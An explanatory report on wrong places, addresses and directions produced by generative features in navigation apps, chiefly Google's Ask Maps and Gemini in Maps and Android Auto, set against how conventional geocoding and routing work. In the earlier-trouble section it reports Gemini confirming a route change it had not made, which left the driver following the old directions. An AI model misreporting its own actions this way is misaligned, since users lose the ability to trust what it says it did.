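# AI-generated location results in navigation apps: wrong places, addresses and directions from features that took over from conventional software

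## How a navigation app finds a place, and what a generative feature changes

A navigation app is a program that finds places on a digital map and directs a traveller to them. Examples include Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, and many cars have similar software built in. For most of their history, these apps looked places up in a database and calculated routes to them. In the past few years, apps and car assistants have also begun to give answers written by generative models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, which compose their output piece by piece from learned probabilities. Some of these answers have named businesses that had closed, put the driver in the wrong place or stated travel times that no program had computed.

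People who complain about these features often conflate three problems. The model may invent a fact, it may accurately repeat a map entry that is outdated or was never right, or a spoken command that used to work may fail without giving the user any false information. Telling these problems apart requires some knowledge of what the older software did. The request "take me to the pharmacy on Main Street" illustrates most of it.

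### From words to a point on the map

The app first turns the words into coordinates, a step called geocoding. (Reverse geocoding turns coordinates into a name or address, as when an app displays the street the driver is on.) A geocoder starts by splitting the text into parts. *Tuning Geocoding Searches* (2026), a guide by MapTiler, which sells a geocoding service, uses the example "1600 Pennsylvania Ave NW, Washington, DC", which the parser splits into house number, street, city and state. The engine then looks for every part in all its indexes at once and tries to combine the matches into one coherent address. It penalizes combinations that make no sense, such as a street that does not exist in the named city.

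"Pharmacy" has to be handled differently because it is a kind of place, not the name of one. Nominatim, an open-source geocoder for the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, translates such words into database tags. In an example from Nominatim's *Search queries*, "pub" becomes the tag "amenity=pub", which limits the search to objects of that type. Not every geocoder can search by type. MapTiler's standard one finds the Eiffel Tower by name but does not support "restaurants near me".

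The search returns a place record, which is the database entry for a business or landmark. It contains the place's name, coordinates, address, hours and status, or as many of these as somebody has filled in. For the query "bakery in berlin wedding", Nominatim's sample reply lists a shop called Ditsch on Lindower Straße, postcode 13347, at latitude 52.5427 and longitude 13.3669. Nominatim includes opening hours only on request, and only if the database has them. The sample reply doesn't show when anyone last checked that the bakery still exists.

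Many streets are called Main Street, so the app also has to rank its candidates. MapTiler lets developers favour results near a point, usually the phone's position or the centre of the visible map, so a search for "Paris" from Texas may put Paris, Texas, first. Developers can also draw a box and exclude everything outside it. Where several places fit the text equally well, Nominatim orders them by a score for how likely people are to search for them. The score comes mainly from the page ranking of the place's Wikipedia article, as Nominatim's *Importance* explains, and a place without an article gets a value from a fixed formula. If two places score almost the same, the one in the better-known area ranks higher. A small-town pharmacy will have a low score, so the driver's position matters a good deal in ranking it.

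Conventional software can already send a driver to the wrong place. If the house number is missing from the data, MapTiler's geocoder falls back to the midpoint of the street, then to the city, the region and the country. On a long street, the pin may land well away from the door. The geocoder returns a relevance score, and a value below 0.5 indicates a loose match or a fallback, but the app's maker decides whether to tell the driver. Autocomplete can also pick the wrong place. Someone who types "123 Main St" may get "123 Main St, Springfield" because that is a popular completion. MapTiler calls such results "hallucinations", although autocomplete has been used in conventional software for years. The rest of this report uses the word more narrowly and excludes results like the Springfield one, because that address is a real entry in a database.

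### From the point to a route

A routing engine is a program that computes a path and travel time over a stored road network. It treats the network as a graph, a set of points joined by links, where each link has a weight such as minutes of driving. The standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes it and surveys faster algorithms that build on it.

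Suppose the driver is at junction H and the pharmacy is at junction P, with junctions A, B and C in between. The travel times in minutes, the same in both directions, are:

- H–A 4, H–B 2
- A–B 1, A–C 3, A–P 6
- B–C 7, C–P 2

The algorithm keeps the shortest time found so far from H to each junction, starting with zero for H and infinity for the rest. In each round, it takes the unprocessed junction with the shortest time and checks whether the roads leading out of it give a quicker route to any neighbouring junctions. If so, it lowers their times.

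| Junction dealt with | A | B | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (0 minutes) | 4 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| B (2 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 9 | ∞ |
| A (3 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C (6 minutes) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| P (8 minutes) | stop | | | |

The fastest route is H–B–A–C–P, which takes eight minutes, while the simpler-looking H–A–P takes ten. Because no road has a negative travel time, a junction's time is final once the algorithm has processed it, so the search can stop once it has processed P, without trying every other path.

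Commercial engines do much of the computation in advance and answer in milliseconds or less, even for a whole continent. Bast and colleagues report that all the leading methods find provably exact solutions. At the time of their survey, Microsoft's Bing Maps, TomTom and the open-source engine OSRM each used a different method.

Navigation apps used machine learning to estimate the travel time on each road long before they had chatbots. Lau (2020) explains in *Google Maps 101* that Google combines live speeds with historical patterns. For example, traffic on a Californian freeway may typically move at 65 miles per hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Lange and Perez (2020), in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*, describe how a neural network predicts travel times for groups of adjoining road segments, after which the system ranks candidate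 routes by arrival time. Live information matters most on short routes, while longer ones rely more on prediction, according to Google's *Data foundation*.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers later used drivers' recorded trips to learn the weights that route search assigns to road links. They inferred how drivers trade off travel time against things like distance and road type. The learned weights raised the share of test trips where the recommended route exactly matched the driver's own from about 43% to about 50%. The system calculates every link's weight once, stores the results in a database and uses an ordinary graph algorithm to find routes.

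These predictions can be wrong, sometimes badly. When lockdowns cut traffic by up to half in early 2020, older traffic patterns became a poor guide, and Google gave more weight to patterns from the previous two to four weeks. Such a model may misjudge the drive to a pharmacy by ten minutes, but it can't invent a pharmacy, because it only outputs numbers for roads already in the database.

### What "deterministic" promises

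Engineers call software deterministic if it follows fixed rules and returns the same output for the same input and data. The geocoder and the route search above are deterministic, though they may not seem so to a driver. The same request can produce different routes at 8 a.m. and at noon because the traffic data have changed. Nominatim's developers mention that newcomers get confused when a browser and a command-line tool return different results for the same search. The results differ because the browser sends the user's preferred language with the query and the tool usually does not.

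Determinism makes errors repeatable, so an engineer can trace a wrong answer to the record or rule that produced it and correct it for everyone. But determinism doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the stored data can be wrong. In the toy network, suppose the city has replaced the road between C and P with a flight of steps, but the stored map still has a road there. The engine will keep recommending H–B–A–C–P at eight minutes, which is provably the fastest route on the stored map, although cars can no longer drive it. The best real route is H–B–A–P, at nine minutes. Or suppose the pharmacy's record has the coordinates of C. The engine will then correctly compute a six-minute route to C instead of to the pharmacy.

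The City of Edinburgh Council had steps installed on Greenside Lane, beside a pub, to keep traffic out. *And finally… out of step*, in Scottish Construction Now, dates the work to October 2023. *Apple and Google received panicked letters from a Scottish council* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Apple Maps and Google Maps kept sending drivers down the lane, and that a Toyota Prius, an SUV and delivery vehicles were among those that got stuck over the following months. The council wrote to both companies and put up a temporary barrier. Google said it corrected its map as soon as it heard, and by 7 February 2024 neither app routed drivers down the lane. The apps had been using stale data, which is information that was once true and that nobody has updated. One delivery driver who got stuck told the BBC that he remembered coming down that way, but he had not driven in the city for about ten years.

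In September 2012 Apple replaced Google Maps on the iPhone with its own app. Complaints led its chief executive, Tim Cook, to apologise within about a week and recommend rival apps, as reported in Scientific American's *Apple CEO*. Not all of the faults were in the place data. *The verdict on Apple's new map app* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012) quotes a reviewer who was driving south in San Francisco while the app showed him heading north, which looks like a failure to determine the car's position. The most serious reports came in December and involved misplaced coordinates in Australia. The app put the city of Mildura in the middle of a desert-like national park, about 70 kilometres from its actual location, and some motorists spent up to 24 hours there without food or water. Victoria Police's *Police concerned with Apple iOS 6 mapping system* (2012) warned that temperatures in the park could reach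 46 degrees. A police inspector told Gelineau (2012), in *iSolated*, that six people had been stranded in 30 days. A day after the warning, drivers from Adelaide got correct directions, but drivers from Melbourne still ended up in the park.

The error likely came from an entry in Australia's official gazetteer. The Register's *Apple updates maps to remove Australia's ghost-city in the desert* (2012) reported that the gazetteer listed "Mildura Rural City" with coordinates inside the park. GPS World added that the entry stood for a local government district of some 22,000 square kilometres, so the point marked the district and not the town. The Register guessed that someone in the chain of data suppliers had kept the more official-sounding name while removing duplicates. The problem is a known one, and MapTiler still warns developers that the centre point of a municipality may lie deep in a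 forest. The Mildura pin was not stale, because the app had used a valid record of the district as the location of the town, and that location was never correct.

Conventional navigation is therefore a poor standard of truth, but each of these errors was in a specific database entry and went away once somebody edited it.

### The same request through a language model

A language model with no connection to a map has no index to search and no road graph when a user says "take me to the pharmacy on Main Street." It relies on parametric memory, which is the information a model retains in its weights from training, with no record that anyone can look up. It might reply, "Main Street Pharmacy, at 214 Main Street, is open until 9 p.m. and about seven minutes away."

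Any part of that made-up sentence could be wrong. The model has to pick a town, perhaps without any information on where the driver is. The name, house number and closing time are plausible for a pharmacy on a Main Street, whether or not this town has one. The seven minutes are the clearest case, because nothing computed them. The true figure in the toy network is eight, so the answer would be nearly right by luck, and the driver could not tell it from a calculated one.

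A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in the sources it was given. An unsupported guess therefore counts even if it happens to be correct. If a model copies "open" from the outdated record of a closed shop, the statement is false, but the fault is in the record, so it is more useful to call this stale data. A model's weights can be stale too. The model may have learned about a pharmacy that shut after its training ended, and then there is no entry for an engineer to edit. Making a model deterministic would not prevent hallucinations, because a model set to pick the most probable continuation every time will tend to give the same invented address to everyone who asks.

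The usual remedy is grounding, which means having a model answer from records or computations fetched from an outside system, not from memory alone. The model sends a structured request, known as a tool call, to another program, such as a geocoder, and uses the result. Google's developer guide to grounding its Gemini models in Google Maps describes the sequence. When a user asks a question, the model calls the Maps tool, which searches Google Maps for matching places, reviews, addresses and hours. The model then writes an answer from the results, and the user gets the text with links to the map entries. One of the guide's examples, similar to the pharmacy request, asks for a cafe with outdoor seating near the corner of "1st and Main". The developer's code attaches coordinates in Los Angeles to indicate which city to search.

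This closes off many of the errors above, but it leaves some openings and adds a few.

The model may answer without calling the tool. A developer has to enable the tool first, and even then the model calls it only if it treats the question as one about places. Otherwise the model answers from what it learned in training, in the same confident prose, and the missing links are the only sign that it didn't use the tool.

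The call may also be flawed. Coordinates are optional, and Google notes that they affect "near me" searches but are unlikely to affect specific ones. A search for a pharmacy on a named street falls between the two. Google's *Introducing new routing features* (2026) advertises a newer model's ability to work out that "union station" means Los Angeles Union Station for someone leaving Los Angeles Airport. The traveller surely meant that station, but the model chose it by interpreting the request, whereas a conventional geocoder would have applied a distance rule that an engineer could inspect.

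The record itself may also be as wrong as Mildura's was. Google promises accuracy in one part of the guide but warns in another that results "may differ from actual conditions". Its terms bar developers from using the service for emergency response.

The model can garble even a good record, because it writes the sentence itself. Google's software returns a list that links parts of the answer to map entries so that readers can check them. In the guide's sample, a sentence about an American restaurant called CanteenM, with a 4.6-star rating and 24-hour opening, is linked to an entry titled "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". The sample is abridged, and the mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of name. But a link is evidence only that the model had a record available, and readers have to open it to check whether the sentence matches it.

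Google offers developers two types of grounding, one for places and one for routing, and the default is places only if a developer specifies neither, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. With that default, the model could have the pharmacy's correct name and address but no computed route or travel time. If the user asked how long the drive takes, a figure in the reply would be no better supported than the seven minutes above.

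### Who computes the route

Letting a language model work out the route itself would be a much bigger change, but Google's public statements suggest it is not doing this. In 2026 the company argued for connecting language models to Maps because the models "still rely on static data" and cannot account for live traffic or sudden road closures. According to Google's *Powering the next era of agentic experiences*, directions and live travel times in grounded answers come from "the Google Maps routing engine". In this design, the model interprets the request and phrases the result, while the routing engine still searches the graph.

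The amount of computation a learned model would need is one reason to expect this to last. The 2023 study of learned road costs also considered a learned policy, a model that chooses each turn as it goes. Such a model would have to run at every step of the route for every request, which the researchers judged computationally untenable in many online settings. The study was not about language models, and computing has become cheaper since. But conventional software already gives an exact answer in milliseconds, and it is difficult to see what an app would gain by giving that up.

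Google's statements concern products for developers and are less explicit about the consumer app. They don't cover Apple, Waze or the Chinese apps Amap and Baidu Maps. Companies tend to be secretive about their routing algorithms, as Bast and colleagues remarked in 2015. Nothing in Google's statements suggests that a language model computes its routes, but that doesn't establish that no large app uses one for routing.

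### Features added and functions replaced

How much a wrong answer matters depends partly on what else the user can do. Some generative features work alongside the old software. For example, a driver who distrusts what Ask Maps, a conversational search in Google Maps, says about the pharmacy can type the name into the ordinary search box and get a place record. Immersive Navigation, which Google presented in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, also adds visual features, such as a preview of the destination and the building's entrance.

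Other features take over a job that conventional software used to do. Google introduced Gemini into hands-free navigation as a way to find budget restaurants with vegan options along a route, which the old voice commands could hardly have done. Gemini now handles the simple commands too. Google's help pages list "Navigate home", "Add stop", "Mute guidance" and "Avoid tolls" among the commands for Gemini, and on Android Auto, Google's in-car system, Gemini is replacing the older Google Assistant.

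A command such as "Stop navigating" has one correct outcome. Older assistants matched it to a fixed action, but a language model has to interpret the words and then issue the right tool call. If it replies pleasantly and the guidance continues, the driver has lost a voice command that used to work, even though the exchange may contain no false statement and so no hallucination. Better map data would not fix this, and a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot use a search box instead.

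## Ask Maps: conversational place search in Google Maps

Google has been adding generative features to Maps since the autumn of 2024, when the app had more than two billion users. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Answers In Google Maps* (2024) describes early features that let users ask for ideas such as "things to do with friends at night", read summaries of a place's reviews and ask questions about a business. Fortune (2024) took the launch as a sign that Google was increasingly confident of preventing hallucinations. Google also offered a version to outside developers and said it had gone through a fact-checking procedure called "grounding", although grounding fetches records for a model, which isn't the same as checking what the model writes.

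In November 2025 Google put Gemini into hands-free navigation. Fortune (2025) reported that Google promised built-in safeguards would keep Maps from sending drivers down the wrong road. Gemini was to draw its information from the roughly 250 million places in the Maps database.

Google launched Ask Maps in the United States and India on 12 March 2026. The user taps a button and types or speaks a question, then gets a written answer with a map of the suggested places. Google's examples include finding somewhere to charge a phone without queuing for coffee, and finding a public tennis court with lights that is available tonight. Google said at the time that its database held over 300 million places, with reviews from more than 500 million contributors. Ask Maps also personalizes its answers, using information such as the places the user has searched for or saved.

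On 6 August, Daniel (2026) announced in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* that Ask Maps was launching in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan and Mexico, and in English in more than 150 other countries and territories. On 16 November, Google began extending it to about 30 European countries, including Germany, Spain and the UK. This brought the total to more than 200 countries and territories, according to Google's count reported in EconoTimes' *Google Expands Ask Maps in Europe* (2026).

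In the United States, Ask Maps can also put a dish in the user's cart at a restaurant on the way home, ready for the user to review and order. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) describes the November additions. Ask Maps can now plan multi-day trips and search the user's saved lists wherever it is available, but for now it can book appointments with hairdressers or garages only in the United States. A wrong answer about a place could previously send someone on a wasted walk, and it can now also lead to an order or a booking.

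Waze, which Google also owns, is at an earlier stage. Berkovich (2026) announced on 13 July, in *Waze rolls out new customization features and more Gemini updates*, that members of Waze's beta community could use Gemini to find a destination by voice. The driver asks for a coffee shop that is open right now, or the nearby petrol station with the lowest prices, and gets a list of options. Both requests depend on information that can change within hours, so the answers can be wrong if that information is out of date.

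### How a grounded answer comes together

Google has not published the full design of Ask Maps. Its announcements name the data the feature uses, but not the searches it runs or any check it makes on the finished text. The best available guide is the documentation for Grounding with Google Maps, the service for developers. Google has also described the Gemini features it launched in its own app in India as "grounded" in its data on places. The consumer app could still work differently from the developer service, so any explanation of an Ask Maps error involves some guesswork.

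In one example from Google Cloud, a user asks whether a restaurant called The Italian Place is good for children, whether it offers takeout and what its rating is. The developer's program sends the question to Gemini with the Maps tool switched on.

The tool returns place records, each with a title, a link and an identifier, and some with links to individual reviews. The model can draw on fields such as the address, the opening hours, how busy the place gets, and whether it is wheelchair accessible or serves vegetarian food. It can also use less clear-cut fields, notably "menu highlights" and "review insights", when no yes-or-no field covers the question.

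Gemini then writes the reply. The sample reply describes the restaurant, in Alexandria, Virginia, as good for children and offering takeout, and gives its rating as 4.2 stars from 411 reviews.

In the sample, the list that links the text to its records has only one entry. That entry ends at character 79, the full stop after "takeout", and points to the record for The Italian Place. The sentence about the rating has no entry, possibly because Google shortened the sample, but the rating probably came from the same record.

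The sample also gives a different restaurant, Hank's Pasta Bar, the same link as The Italian Place, and the review listed under Hank's has The Italian Place's identifier. This is most likely a mistake by whoever prepared the page. In live data, a mix-up like that could lead a model to describe one restaurant using another's reviews, with links that appear to support the description.

Travel questions work in much the same way. The routing engine returns a duration, a distance and the route line, and the model puts them into words. In a sample about walking from a New York hotel to a restaurant, the text gives the time as "about 10-15 minutes", although the engine returns a single figure. The rounding is harmless here, but it shows that the model rewords even computed numbers before they reach the user.

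Google requires developers to show sources directly after the text they support, where the user can see them within one interaction. For voice products, developers must keep a written record of the conversation, with its sources, on a companion screen. This is reasonable for someone planning a trip at home, but someone who hears an answer while driving can't check it until the car has stopped, which may be after they have arrived.

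Grounding helps, and the LimoBench experiment measured how much by asking models the same questions with and without a map database. The published tests of Google's app are much smaller, but they are detailed enough to give some idea of where the remaining errors come from.

### Party-cut pizza in Portland

A reviewer for Droid Life, a website about Android devices, tried Ask Maps a few weeks after the launch announcement. The reviewer asked it to "Find new pizza restaurants with party cut pizza" in Portland, Oregon. The reviewer already knew where in the city to get party-cut pizza, which is cut into squares instead of wedges, and so could easily check the answers.

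The top result was Jerry's Tavern, a Midwestern-style bar that has never sold pizza. Its owner had become known during the pandemic for selling party-cut pizza from a different bar, in Portland's Brooklyn area. When he opened the tavern, people hoped he would sell pizza there too, but he announced that the site's size, among other things, made it impossible. Ask Maps recommended the tavern for its pizza and described it as in "the Brooklyn area", although it is in the opposite corner of the city.

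Gemini most likely combined details of two businesses with the same owner. Both false details are true of the pandemic operation, and two unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to match it so well. Droid Life considers this explanation obvious, but it is still an inference because the review doesn't mention which sources Ask Maps linked to.

It's also unclear where the merging happened. "Party cut" is not among the fields that Google Cloud lists, so the model probably relied on reviews, menus or web pages. The error could have come from an old article about the owner or from a review of the tavern that mentioned his pizza.

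The written description gives the wrong neighbourhood, and Droid Life doesn't report where the pin was. If the pin came from the tavern's own record, it would have been across the city from the neighbourhood in the description. Anyone who tapped it for directions would have reached the right bar but found no pizza there.

The reviewer approved of the second suggestion, Prettyboy Pizza. It is a fairly new restaurant that sells pan pizza in squares or rectangles, which the reviewer considered close enough to party cut.

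The third, Cicoria, had served exactly the right kind of pizza but had closed almost two years earlier. This looks like an error from outdated data. Maps may still have listed the restaurant as open, or the listing may have been correct and the model may have relied on old reviews or its training data. Opening Cicoria's ordinary listing that morning would have shown which, but the review doesn't mention anyone doing so.

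How to fix the problem depends on where the error came from. Google lets users report that a place has closed, and once it accepts the edit, everyone sees the change. If the listing was wrong, perhaps nobody had reported it, since two years seems too long for a report to await review. If the error came from the model's parametric memory, correcting the listing would not have removed it.

Ordinary search might also have made some of these mistakes. It could have listed Cicoria if the record was out of date, and even Jerry's Tavern if a customer's review contained the word "pizza". But it would have shown the tavern's name and address and left the user to judge, whereas Ask Maps added a confident description of a pizza place that doesn't exist.

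### A day out in Seattle

In *I let Gemini in Google Maps plan my day*, Johnson (2026), a reviewer for The Verge, describes a much better experience. She asked Ask Maps to plan a day in Seattle by public transport, with lunch, a walk and a coffee shop where she could work, in that order. She wanted to visit two neighbourhoods and be home by 4:30. The first suggestions suited her tastes, but she had been to those places recently, so she needed some back-and-forth to settle on a plan.

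She had lunch at Tacos Chukis, a restaurant at the back of a building with no sign on the pavement. Ask Maps directed her to the right spot, and the restaurant had opened 15 minutes before she walked in. She finished early and asked for a unique shop nearby to visit before walking north to the park. Ask Maps recommended Elliott Bay Books and gave its location as "one block east". The bookshop exists and she likes it, but following the directions would have meant walking ten minutes the wrong way in pouring rain.

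When she pointed this out, Ask Maps suggested Kobo, a shop selling Japanese goods, which was just what she wanted. Johnson calls the bookshop's location the only major hallucination of the day.

The model seems to have written the direction without data to support it. Elliott Bay Books exists, and nothing in the review suggests that its map record was wrong. But "one block east" describes where the shop is relative to the user, so no place record can contain it. A program can calculate it by subtracting one pair of coordinates from the other and scaling the result. If the model had no such result, it would have had to make up a plausible direction. This explanation is an inference, and Ask Maps may instead have measured from the wrong starting point, such as an earlier stop in the plan.

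Johnson had only small disappointments for the rest of the day. Ask Maps suggested the conservatory in Volunteer Park without mentioning the $6 admission, and it recommended a cardamom bun that the café had run out of. She left the café at 3:40, the time given in the plan, and got home at 4:26.

She also noticed that the model does not generate transit directions itself. The user opens the ordinary Google Maps directions, which include live information. This fits Google's statements to developers that the routing engine computes the route. It may also explain why a day of bus trips went to schedule while a walk to a shop around the corner did not.

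TechRadar's *My phone is about to die* was also favourable. Reviewer Eric Hal Schwartz asked where he could charge his phone without buying anything, and Ask Maps suggested a public library or a transit hub and marked some nearby. When he asked for a cosy, quiet place to meet friends halfway, it suggested restaurants sensibly located between two neighbourhoods.

Ask Maps handled vaguer questions less well. Schwartz asked for "a hidden gem that is easy to get to tonight" and got highly rated places that were not hidden. He concluded that the software had interpreted "hidden gem" as "highly reviewed". If so, it misinterpreted the question, but its answers may not have contained any false statements.

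Schwartz judged the answers by how well they fitted his questions, and he doesn't describe visiting any of the places. His test would not have revealed that a library had closed or that a restaurant had the wrong atmosphere. Johnson visited every place on her list, and Droid Life's reviewer already knew the restaurants, so their tests were more likely to catch errors.

### Earlier trouble with Gemini in navigation

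Reviewers had already run into different problems with Gemini in navigation. Captain (2025), in *Google Maps Gets Chatty with Gemini AI Integration*, tried it on a bicycle in Astoria, New York. It easily handled a request for good bars and the follow-up "What about cafes?", and it gave him a route to his regular café, Mighty Oak, and told him when it closed.

Then he asked what reviews said about the place, and the software replied that it didn't understand. When he tried "Reviews of Mighty Oak" instead, he heard a summary of critics' reviews of the 2020 film *Mighty Oak*.

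The software had matched the name to the wrong thing. The summary itself may well have been accurate, in which case it was not a hallucination. A conventional search over map records alone could not have made this mistake, because those records don't include films. Captain attributes the mix-up to Google's decision to let the assistant answer questions on any subject. It also listed the ingredients of spaghetti carbonara when he asked. Gemini may not have handled every request, since the introductory screen still referred to "your Google Assistant", the older software that Gemini was replacing.

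Tech Brew's *Google's Gemini for navigation is full of trivia* (2026) describes tests on foot and by bicycle in California and New York. Gemini always knew which neighbourhood the reviewer was in. It correctly identified Shopsin's, in Manhattan's Essex Market, and the 2004 film about it from a vague hint about a diner in a documentary. It did worse when asked to change a route.

In Livermore, California, the reviewer wanted to use a nearby trail instead of the pavement. Gemini correctly described the route he had in mind, but the new directions added 13 miles and went through Pleasanton, the next city. He noticed that the map had only one labelled trailhead, although the trail runs between the two cities. The routing engine may therefore have found a good path to the only point it had for the trail. The Mildura error was similar, because a single point represented a whole district. A better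 language model or routing engine would not fix this unless the map stored the trail's other entrances.

He used Gemini to plan a Valentine's Day shopping trip in Manhattan. He rejected a jewellery shop on the proposed route and chose a gift shop and a chocolate shop instead. Gemini responded that it had updated the directions, but when he set off, they still led to the jewellery shop.

In this case the map data were probably fine, but the software confirmed a change it had not made. The model may have written the confirmation without sending the change to the navigation program, or the change may have failed in transmission. The hallucinated confirmation hid the failed command until the user was on the move. He eventually found it easier to stop and type.

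The previous summer, the same reviewer had asked ChatGPT about a trail through the Adirondack Mountains. It said one stretch was 25 miles long, then 15, when it was actually 41. It also described wide shoulders and rolling terrain where the roads were narrow and steep. ChatGPT seems to have answered without using any map data. Gemini's mistakes were narrower, and each involved real places.

A TechRadar reviewer had no such trouble in *I tried talking to Google Maps with Gemini*. On a walk, the reviewer asked for the best coffee shops along the way and which had the highest score. The map showed several almost at once, with their ratings. Google Maps can answer a question like that almost entirely from fields in the place records.

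### Did the safeguards work?

Google made its most specific promise in November 2025, when Amanda Leicht Moore, a product director, answered a question from Captain. She told him that Gemini used information about actual places, so there should be "no hallucinations" about where to stop. She said it might show anything users could find by searching Maps, but nothing else. Captain asked if that meant there was no chance of hallucination. Google later replied by email that users see a disclaimer about Gemini's capabilities when they set it up, though Captain had not come across one.

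The promise held up in a narrow sense in these tests, since none of the reviewers who used Gemini in Maps reported a business that had never existed. Jerry's Tavern and Elliott Bay Books are real, and Cicoria was a real business that no longer exists. This is a considerable improvement on a model that relies only on its training data.

But most people would take the promise to mean that they can believe what the app says about a place, and in that sense it failed on the first question Droid Life asked. Restricting answers to places in a database limits which names can appear, but the model can still attribute one business's pizza to another or place a bookshop on the wrong side of the user.

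Leicht Moore's promise was about Gemini in navigation. Ask Maps launched four months later and takes more open-ended questions, and Google didn't repeat the promise in its launch post.

The promise about the wrong road is harder to judge. The reviewers who tested Ask Maps reported no bad routes. Tech Brew's reviewer got two bad routes from Gemini in navigation, both on roads that were presumably real but towards a destination he didn't want. A safeguard on the routing engine would not have caught either error, since the engine seems to have computed routes from the input it received, though a cyclist facing 13 extra miles probably won't care which part of the system was at fault.

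### How often does Ask Maps get it wrong?

We can't answer that from these tests. Two of the three suggestions in Droid Life's test were bad, but three is a tiny sample. Suppose the three places were independent random draws from everything Ask Maps suggests, and let p be the share of all its suggestions that are bad.

By the usual 95% standard, the test is compatible with almost any error rate p, from about 9% to about 99%. The lower limit is the value of p at which two or more bad results would turn up only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025. The upper limit is the value at which two or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 1 − p³ = 0.025.

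The three draws weren't random either. They all came from one question about an unusual style of pizza in one city, which probably produces more errors than "Where is the nearest petrol station?" Reviewers may also be more inclined to write about failures than correct answers. Both biases would make the error rate look too high. But reviewers who never visit the suggested places will miss errors, which would make the rate look too low. The published reviews don't show which effect is larger.

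The reviews are also getting old. Droid Life and Johnson tested Ask Maps within weeks of its launch, and Google has changed it repeatedly since. Their tests are hard to repeat because Ask Maps personalizes its results, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

A useful estimate of the error rate would need hundreds of answers. If the true rate were 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points would take a random sample of about 460 answers. Somebody would also have to check every answer against what is actually there, not just against the map, or answers that repeat outdated map records would count as correct.

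Google is in a better position than any journalist to measure how often Ask Maps is wrong. It may use people's chats and feedback to improve its AI features in Maps, and in some circumstances trained human reviewers look at the data. Google did not give an error rate in either its March or its August announcement of Ask Maps features.

The tests do show that these kinds of error occur in ordinary use. Johnson and the Droid Life reviewer asked for lunch and a shop, and were not trying to trick the software.

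### Feedback, source links and Tell Maps

Google's help page on the AI features in Maps covers location data, personalization and privacy, but not the accuracy of the answers. Google may warn users elsewhere, such as in the setup disclaimer it described to Captain.

A separate help page for using Ask Maps on a computer has no warning about accuracy either, but it includes Google's instructions for reporting a bad answer. Users tap a thumbs-down button under the response, choose a reason and describe the problem.

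Source links are more useful than a general warning because they let the user check something specific. Johnson thought that Ask Maps showed the sources of its suggestions reasonably well. How much the links help depends on the error. Opening Cicoria's record would have exposed the mistake if the record listed it as closed, but a stale record would have seemed to confirm that it was open. The listing for Elliott Bay Books would have shown the correct address, but the user would still have had to compare it with their own position to find out that "one block east" was wrong.

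In August Google announced Tell Maps, which lets people correct the map by conversation. A user can type or say what has changed, or upload a photo of a shop's sign. Maps reads the new opening hours from the photo and prompts the user to confirm them before it submits the edit. According to Digital Shift Media's *Google Maps Now Takes Edits by Voice*, the option also appears in a menu under each business in an Ask Maps answer, so a user who notices that a listed restaurant has closed can report it from the answer. Daniel adds that Google's protection systems review suggested edits for accuracy, as they do other contributions. At launch, Tell Maps was available only in the United States.

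Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tell Maps Starts To Roll Out* (2026) describes the experience of an early user, Claudia Tomina. She tried to report that a business didn't exist, but Tell Maps couldn't find the listing, which was for a service-area business (one that travels to its customers). A tip she posted went into review. When she asked Tell Maps to leave a review of a business for her, it gave her a link to write one herself.

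Tell Maps could correct only some of the errors in these tests. A report would fix the Cicoria error if the place's record was out of date. It might help with Jerry's Tavern, since someone could add a tip that the bar has no pizza, but the model could still find old reviews and articles about the owner. It could not fix the "one block east" error, because there is no record to edit and the next user would be standing somewhere else.

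It could also introduce new errors. If a user mentions that there is more parking behind a building, Ask Maps can pass the tip on to others, so text from strangers goes directly into the model's source material. Darren Shaw, commenting on the rollout, pointed out that a business owner could use the feature to tell Google that a competitor is rude and provides poor service, and he was waiting to see how Google would handle such sabotage.

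Waze also accepts spoken corrections, such as a road closure or an outdated address. Berkovich explains that Gemini only interprets the report, and local map editors verify the suggestion before they change the map.

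## Gemini in place of Google Assistant on Android Auto

Ask Maps leaves the ordinary search box in place, but drivers have less choice on Android Auto, which puts a phone's maps, music and messages on the car's screen. There, Gemini has fully replaced Google Assistant, the voice assistant Google launched in 2016. A driver who says "Hey Google" now talks to a language model, whether asking for a dog-friendly barbecue restaurant or just directions home.

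### Assistant's retirement

Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android Auto on 20 November 2025. In *Gemini is here for Android Auto*, Kim (2025), a senior director at Google, announced a worldwide rollout in 45 languages over the following months for people who already used Gemini on their phones. More than 250 million cars supported Android Auto at the time. Kim wrote that drivers would keep the hands-free features they relied on and would no longer have to remember exact phrases. On a help page, Google promised that Gemini "will understand the same commands as Google Assistant".

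The deadline for Assistant moved more than once. The help page gave March 2026, but MobileSyrup's *March 2026 is the end for Google Assistant* (2025) pointed out that this date applied only to Android Auto. Another version of the page gives only the year 2026 for the transition. In the spring, drivers who disliked Gemini could still change back to Assistant in the Android Auto settings. Android Authority's *Android Auto users say Gemini won't stop talking* gave instructions and warned that the change would apply to all of the user's devices.

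In August, Google emailed users the final date, 4 September 2026, when it would start removing Assistant from phones, tablets, watches, headphones and cars that run Android Auto from a phone. The removal would take a few weeks, and users could not switch back afterwards, according to Li in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*.

By late September the option to return to Assistant was disappearing. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option on three phones from different makers. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, reports that Google completed the removal that month, at least in the United States and some other regions.

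Drivers can no longer officially switch back to Google Assistant, but in October they could still do so unofficially. A Reddit user uninstalled the updates to the Google app, opened Assistant from Google's app store and could then choose between the assistants again. Rao (2026), in *Tired of Gemini?*, got the same method to work on a Pixel phone but expected Google to block it eventually.

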